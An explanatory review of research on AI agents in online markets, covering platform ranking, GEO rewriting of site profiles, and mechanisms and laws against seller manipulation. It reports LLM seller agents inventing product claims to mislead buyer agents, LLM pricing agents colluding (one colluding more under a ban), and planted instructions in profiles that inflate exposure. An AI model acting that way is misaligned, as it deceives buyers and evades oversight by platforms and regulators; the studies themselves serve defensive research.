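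*Price Salience and Product Choice* reports a field experiment with real sellers on the ticket marketplace StubHub. When the site showed its fees upfront, people bought fewer and lower-quality tickets, and revenue fell. Sellers listed better tickets when the fees were harder to see. Sellers can therefore change what they offer as well as what they charge, and a platform may lose money by making prices clearer.

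### When platforms and sellers exploit the same agent

Platforms decide the order in which agents see products, and sellers write the descriptions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) argues that each can learn to exploit agents' biases without communicating with the other. This tacit collusion is "vertical" because platforms and sellers operate at different stages of a sale. Unlike rival sellers who keep prices high, a platform and its sellers do not compete, so they are not tempted to undercut each other.

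Affonso simulated a platform with six sellers, whose products differed in quality and had fixed prices. The platform chose how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments, which products got a badge, and whether to display a decoy, an option that makes another product look better. Sellers chose how much to manipulate their product descriptions and how much to pay for a high rank. The platform and sellers both learned through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in earlier pricing experiments. The table shows consumer surplus (the chosen product's quality minus its price), averaged over 100 runs.

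| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added up, consumers would lose 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. They lost 37.1%, more than twice as much. The gap looks large partly because sellers who adapt alone help consumers, which lowers the sum. Consumers lose only about ten percentage points more when both sellers and the platform adapt than when the platform adapts alone.

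Manipulation by sellers can help consumers here because it costs nothing and works best near the top of the page. If the platform ranks by quality, the best products are at the top and gain the most from manipulation. In a separate test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' behaviour helped consumers even when payments had two thirds of the weight in the ranking. It harmed consumers only when the ranking ignored quality.

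#### How realistic the simulated agent is

The agent in this simulation is a formula, not a language model. It gives each product

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as the formula from the ACES shopping experiments. The bonuses represent biases towards position, badges, decoys and manipulative text. The top position alone adds 1.30. Affonso puts the range of scores from quality and price at about 0.15, but with the published qualities and prices, the best product scores only 0.054 more than the worst.

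Affonso bases the position bonus on ACES, which found position effects of roughly this size. But ACES also found that agents respond to price. The difference between the highest and lowest prices in Affonso's market changes the score by only 0.05, whereas the same relative difference in ACES would have changed Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.69.

The simulated agent therefore barely responds to quality and price. Without any biases, it would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.139, lower than when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent. Consumers do well in the first row of the table because the platform puts the best product first and gives it a badge, and the agent follows these cues. The simulation provides little evidence about how much an agent that judges products competently would lose.

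The result for the platform alone is also hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the platform earns money only when the winning seller has paid for its rank. No seller paid in those runs, so the platform would have earned nothing whatever it did and had no profit to learn from. The claim that joint adaptation more than doubles the expected harm depends on this result.

Affonso tested a version with three times the weight on quality and all the biases set to equal strength. The joint harm still exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 10.6 percentage points. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in real markets is unknown.

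### When accurate AI raises prices

An AI system that ranks products perfectly can still lead to higher prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a market with three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them and takes a commission on their sales, while the third is sold elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers see only the two hosted products. With AI, they can get any of the three, and the AI has accurate data on how much each shopper values quality.

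Guo and colleagues compare two uses of AI. With assistance, a recommender shows each shopper the two products that suit them best, and the shopper chooses. With delegation, a buyer agent picks the best product and the shopper only approves the purchase. Shoppers who compare products themselves give too much weight to price or quality, whichever differs more proportionally, and in the model's equilibria this is always price.

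#### How a recommender can soften competition

Suppose the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products. Without AI, the middle seller competes for shoppers who don't want to spend much. An AI recommender also offers these shoppers the low-quality product, and shows the high- and middle-quality products to shoppers who care more about quality.

The middle seller has to charge everyone the same price, so if it cuts that price to compete with the cheap product, it earns less from the shoppers who would have paid more. It may therefore stop competing for the shoppers who might buy the cheap product. The high-quality seller then faces a less aggressive rival, and both hosted sellers raise their prices. In other cases, the middle seller competes for both groups and both prices fall. If the platform hosts the high- and low-quality products instead, a recommender always lowers both prices,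 because it introduces a closer rival for each.

Even then, some shoppers can end up worse off. Suppose a shopper values the high-quality product at $100, the middle one at $80 and the low-quality one at $40, but counts only 60% of a product's value when comparing prices. Without AI, the high-quality product costs $50 and the low-quality one $15. To the shopper, the high-quality product seems to offer a gain of $10 ($60 − $50) and the low-quality one a gain of $9 ($24 − $15). The shopper therefore buys the high-quality one, and the true gain is $50 ($100 − $50).

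A recommender then correctly shows the high-quality product, now $48, and the middle one at $35. The shopper sees a gain of $60 − $48 = $12 from the first and $48 − $35 = $13 from the second, and buys the second. The true gain is only $45, even though the better product is listed at a lower price than before. Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox".

#### How a buyer agent can raise prices

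A buyer agent avoids that mistake because it counts quality in full, but this also lets sellers charge more for quality. In an example using Guo and colleagues' formulas, the three products have qualities of 4, 3 and 1, and shoppers' value for each unit of quality is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Without AI, shoppers count 80% of the value of quality, and the platform hosts the two better products.

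| | No AI | Buyer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the high-quality product | $49 | $60 |
| Price of the middle-quality product | $18 | $21 |
| Price of the low-quality product | not on offer | $3 |
| Average gain per shopper | $156 | $148 |

The hosted sellers' revenue and the platform's commission both rise by 19%, while shoppers lose overall. If shoppers had fully considered quality from the start, the two prices without AI would have been $62 and $23, and the agent would have lowered both.

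The platform's choice of products therefore affects who gains from AI:

| Platform hosts | Recommender | Buyer agent |
|---|---|---|
| High and low quality | Shoppers gain, platform loses | Either, both or neither can gain |
| High and middle quality | Either or both can gain | Either or neither can gain, but not both |

"Shoppers gain" here means that their total gain rises, even if some individuals lose. Where the model gives a clear prediction for every AI design, the platform does at least as well with a buyer agent and the two better products as with any other design. That design can still leave both the platform and shoppers worse off than without AI. The outside seller gains in every case because it had no customers before.

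These results are mathematical, and nobody has tested them on real shoppers. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what each shopper wants and can't be manipulated, which the experiments on real agents contradict.

### Blocking outside agents

A platform can also try to control which agents shop on it. Amazon has gone to court to keep out the shopping agent in Perplexity's browser, Comet, although Amazon's own services send shoppers beyond its marketplace. Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's Shop Direct covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that its Buy for Me agent can order tens of millions of them.

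The public dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Perplexity's AI shopping bot began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026, a court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

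The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It also said a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

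The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, and the lawsuit continued after it, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes. Rijo therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. In practice, Amazon was still blocking outside agents in November 2026.

Platforms may have legitimate reasons to restrict agents, such as security, but a block also protects their income, much as phone-only cancellation does. An outside agent can ignore a platform's sponsored products and compare its prices with other shops' prices. If only the platform's own agent can shop there, the platform controls both the ranking and the agent that reads it.

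## Rules and platform designs that change sellers' incentives

A platform that controls what agents see can exploit them, but it can also make honesty profitable for sellers. It can show how products have performed, send more business to sellers who keep their promises, or penalise those who collude. Model developers and lawmakers can change sellers' incentives too. In simulations, measures that changed what sellers earned generally worked better than warnings and written bans, although sellers could find ways round most of these measures.

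### Putting usage records next to claims

In the Toolflation experiment, sellers could claim that a tool returned data it had never provided, because buyers saw only the description. A store that runs the tools can see what they return, and Tang and colleagues suggest that stores show a record of this beside each description. A buyer agent might then see that a tool advertised as finding prices, ratings and stock levels had found prices 98% of the time but had never found stock levels. They did not test this, but they cite evidence that a simpler remedy, warning buyer agents, has little effect.

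When sellers can prove their claims, good ones have a reason to do so even if no rule requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 for sellers who can prove how good their product is or say nothing, but cannot lie. Suppose four kettles look the same but are worth $60, $50, $40 and $30 to a buyer, depending on how quiet they are. If no seller publishes a noise test, buyers will pay the average, $45. The seller of the best kettle therefore publishes its test and gets $60. The other three are now worth $40 on average, so the seller of the $50 kettle publishes too. That leaves an average of $35, and the seller of the $40 kettle follows. Buyers can then infer that the one kettle without a published test is the noisiest. A similar process occurs in Akerlof's market for lemons, but there the best sellers leave because they cannot prove their quality.

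The argument fails if proof costs too much. If a test costs $12, the seller of the best kettle still publishes a result, because it keeps $48. The seller of the $50 kettle would keep only $38, which is less than the $40 that buyers pay for an untested kettle, so three kettles remain untested. The argument also fails if buyers don't treat a missing test as bad news, and an AI agent may not notice that a listing has no test result. Usage records avoid both problems, because the store already has the data and can publish it for every product.

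Sellers could still try to distort the records. A vendor might send its own tool thousands of easy requests to raise the tool's recorded success rate. New products also have no record, and a store can record only what it observes. For example, a shop can count how many people return a kettle but can't observe how well it works in their homes.

### Giving more business to sellers who deliver

A platform can also use its records to influence which seller gets the next customer. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, tested this in a simulated market of 100 websites. Before seeing any documents, a user's agent reads short profiles of the sites and picks which ones to ask. It then answers the request and cites the documents it used. The requests came from a log of real searches, replayed in order. Ten of the sites had agents that could rewrite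 the sites' profiles after each day to win more citations, while the other 90 profiles never changed.

The researchers' mechanism, Delivery-Evidence Credit, works in four steps:

1. The platform looks for similar past requests where an answer cited a site's documents. If a cited title also fits the new request, the platform adds a note about it to the site's profile. One note stated that an answer about how fjords form had used Wikipedia's page on fjords.
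2. The user's agent picks sites from the profiles and notes.
3. The platform withdraws a chosen site if it has changed its profile since registering, and if the agent has picked it at least twice for similar requests without ever citing it. The platform can fill one freed place with another site that has a past citation.
4. The platform records which sites the answer cites. These records affect the next day's notes, and each site uses its own results when it rewrites its profile.

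The agent picked Academia.edu for a request about the history of golf tourism in Spain because the site's profile now recommended it for research. Answers to similar requests had never cited Academia.edu, so the platform replaced it with the Guardian, which had supplied a document for an earlier question about Spanish golf courses.

The table shows the results over 60 days. Quality runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the most relevant sites or documents came first. The last column gives more weight to earlier citations.

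| Version | Quality of chosen sites | Quality of cited documents | Ten sites' share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 51.9 | 41.3 | 5.1% |
| Rewriting | 50.7 | 40.9 | 7.6% |
| Rewriting, withdrawals only | 50.9 | 41.1 | 7.1% |
| Rewriting, notes only | 52.1 | 41.2 | 6.4% |
| Rewriting, notes and withdrawals | 52.8 | 41.6 | 7.3% |

With the full mechanism, the agent chose slightly better sites than before anyone rewrote a profile, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra citations. Their profiles also became more accurate. By the end, the share of claims with no record of delivery was 43.8% lower than with rewriting alone.

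These effects are small, and they varied between runs. In two repeats, rewriting lowered the quality of chosen sites by 0.4 and 1.2 points, and the mechanism raised it by 1.4 and 2.0. The ten sites kept 83% of their extra citations in one repeat and 63% in the other.

The researchers also compared the mechanism with other approaches over 30 days. The table shows how many points higher its quality scores were.

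| Alternative | Chosen sites | Cited documents |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Show the agent records of similar requests | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Delete typical GEO phrases | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Reject suspicious profiles | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Show the agent the full history | +7.2 | +3.4 |
| Rank sites by overall reputation | +11.3 | +4.5 |

Ranking sites by overall reputation was much worse than doing nothing, probably because a site that is excellent on films may be useless on geology. Showing the agent records of similar requests, which resembles Tang and colleagues' proposal, improved the choice of sites about half as much as the full mechanism did, but it barely improved the cited documents.

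#### Ways round the mechanism

A site can avoid withdrawal by registering an exaggerated profile and never editing it. But in this market, four such profiles, based on earlier methods, gained few citations or lost some.

A more serious weakness is that "delivery" means being cited, which is what sites use GEO to achieve. When the ten sites could rewrite their documents as well as their profiles, the mechanism raised the quality of chosen sites from 50.9 to 52.0, still below the 52.6 measured before any rewriting.

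In another test, planted instructions multiplied the ten sites' exposure by 2.4 and lowered the quality users received by a further 6 points, but a separate check at registration caught these profiles and removed the gain in exposure. The experiment also had no new entrants, so it did not test whether a good newcomer could compete without a record.

### Rewarding checkable facts

Platforms often try to penalise suspicious edits, but a partial defence can sometimes encourage attacks, and good pages may share features with manipulative ones, such as clear headings and plenty of figures. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) therefore combines the penalty with a reward in a mechanism called VCR.

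In their simulation, a seller rewrites its pages over five rounds, each time knowing the platform's last defence. The platform compares the old and new versions and gives each page a score:

score = match × size of edit − reward

The match ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the page fits patterns that a language model found in the seller's rewrites. The reward grows, up to a limit, with the number of facts supported by the old version that the new version makes more prominent. The platform puts pages with the lowest scores first in the model's input and removes none.

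Suppose two earbud sellers each make edits of size 0.5 that match the suspicious patterns at 0.8, so both start with a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. One moves the battery life, sweat resistance and weight to the top of its page. If each fact lowers the score by 0.1, its score falls to 0.1. The other adds "industry-leading" and "expert-recommended", which don't lower its score, so it stays at 0.4 and ranks lower.

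Xu and colleagues score each defence by adding two percentages: the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes, and the change in those pages' visibility compared with no rewriting. On this score, the VCR defence beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 points across three sets of queries and three models.

However, this total is a poor measure of a defence. If rewriting alone doesn't change visibility, the two percentages cancel out and every defence scores zero. The table shows visibility on shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, calculated from the published percentages, with visibility before rewriting set to 100.

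| Defence | After rewriting, defence off | After rewriting, defence on | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | 101 | 98 | 0.7 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 99 | 49 | −0.6 |
| Delete typical GEO phrases | 99 | 100 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 119 | 102 | 16.6 |

VCR scored well largely because sellers responded with rewrites that would have gained 19% without a defence. The benefit to users depends on whether those pages were better. An AI judge rated them 0.760 on average, compared with 0.741 for pages under the next best defence, and the largest lead was in factuality. The answers that users saw barely improved, from 0.515 to 0.520. In the market of 100 websites, VCR improved the choice of sites by only 0.2 points.

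VCR scored lower when sellers knew the rule, but still well above a warning. Evidence written by sellers is a greater danger. When the platform checked claims against a supporting page written by the seller, it missed many invented ones. VCR therefore compares each page only with its previous version, which tests whether the claims are consistent, not whether they are true. If a kettle's page had falsely claimed 40 decibels from the start, the seller would earn a reward for moving that figure to the top.

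The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the model the same information about checkable facts but left the pages in their original order.

### Testing and training the models that sell

In Toolflation, the amount sellers exaggerated depended mostly on which model they ran on. Tang and colleagues therefore propose testing a model's honesty before anyone uses it as a seller. Existing tests mostly check whether a model deceives the person it is talking to, but a false listing misleads someone else's agent. The proposed test would give the model accurate information about a product, a reason to exaggerate, and instructions that don't say whether to be honest. The score would be the number of claims the model makes that contradict the information it was given.

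A short test might be enough, because in each market where buyers' success collapsed, unsupported claims had by the third rewrite passed the highest level seen in the other markets. They passed it in or before the round when buyers' success first fell, so a store could also use the count of unsupported claims as an alarm.

A vendor could evade the test by using a model that failed it, since the store sees only the finished listing. The vendor could also use a model that passed and tell it to make sales by any means.

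#### Training for stable markets

Karten and colleagues trained the model Qwen 3.5 9B to prevent the price wars that bankrupted firms in their simulation. At first, all five firms in the training market aimed to keep their prices above cost. As more firms survived, the researchers replaced some of them with ordinary competitors. The competitors ran on a fixed copy of the untrained model.

To compare models, the researchers combined results from the price-war and used-car markets into an Economic Alignment Score:

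score = ¼ × [(1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility) + fraud detection rate × (1 − share of deceptive purchases) + survival rate + profit]

Training raised Qwen's score from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models were not consistently better.

The score leaves out what buyers pay. It measures welfare by the survival rate of firms, so bankruptcies count twice, and higher profits raise the score. A cartel with steady, high prices could therefore do well on three of the four parts. The average price during training settled near $2.00, twice the cost of a unit and well above the roughly $1.33 that would have covered the firms' overheads. Buyers may have gained a more reliable market but paid higher prices.

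The trained model also never faced rivals that kept learning, so a competitor might find ways to exploit its steady price.

### Discouraging collusion

Garra tested three measures against collusion in the soap market from the earlier pricing experiments. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1.

- A warning in the agents' instructions told them that the market was monitored.
- Expected damages reduced a seller's profit each round. The deduction was the seller's accumulated overcharges multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with prices. The agents saw only their reduced profits and did not know the rule.
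- A third seller entered the market and set random prices around $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 rounds with the instructions that had produced the higher prices.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 3 of 7 |
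| Random entrant | $1.33 | $1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The ranking of the warning and the damages is uncertain because it rests on seven runs of one model. Damages would be hard to calculate, because a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price from costs and demand it cannot fully observe. The entrant had the largest effect, but using one in practice would require someone to supply the goods it sells.

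#### Published sanctions

*Institutional AI* describes a test of published sanctions in a market where two firms decide how much of two products to make. Each product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, for example with one making only soap and the other only shampoo, so that neither faces a rival.

The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and one with a public schedule of escalating penalties. In the third market, a program checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

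Three models, playing against themselves and each other, completed 90 runs under each set of rules. The table shows how many of those runs ended in collusion.

| Rules | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Public sanctions | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ban alone had little effect, and GPT-5 mini colluded more under the ban than without it. Publishing the sanctions did not completely deter firms, since the program still took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

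To deter collusion, a sanction has to satisfy

probability of a sanction × its cost ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the soap market, each company earns $11.45 more a week at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. If the authorities penalise half of the weeks in which companies collude, each penalty has to be at least $22.90 to offset that gain.

The program detected collusion partly from how concentrated output was and how far firms specialised, and the researchers judged success by the same two measures. Firms could therefore have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while still restricting output. Their total profits fell by 16%, but fines probably account for some of that drop, so it does not measure how much buyers saved.

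### Competition and consumer law

The sanctions in that experiment punish a pattern of output without proof of an agreement, which competition law generally doesn't do. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", and UK law has a similar rule. Sellers who keep prices high only by reacting independently to each other generally break none of these laws. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in March 2026 that it can use AI agents to detect breaches of competition and consumer law.

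Consumer law applies more directly to false claims. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is guidance for businesses that use agents for tasks such as answering customers, processing refunds or recommending products. The CMA says a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal. The guidance is not legally binding, but existing law applies in the same way to human and AI agents, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaches, including misleading practices (Ashurst's *Free agent?*).

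This liability gives vendors a reason to tell their seller agents to be accurate, but it does less to deter sellers who can return under another name.

The law is less clear about a false claim that only a buyer's agent reads. Under UK and EU rules, whether a practice is misleading generally depends on whether it would mislead an average consumer, and American law applies a similar test based on a reasonable consumer. Someone whose agent buys a noisy kettle listed as "whisper-quiet" is no better off than someone who read the listing and bought it themselves. But a court might have to decide whether a claim can mislead a person who never saw it.

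A European Commission review in 2024 concluded that current EU law no longer protects consumers adequately online, according to the law firm AKD's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page lists manipulative website designs, influencer marketing, addictive products and unfair personalisation among the expected topics. These are all ways of influencing people, and none specifically covers text written to sway users' AI agents.
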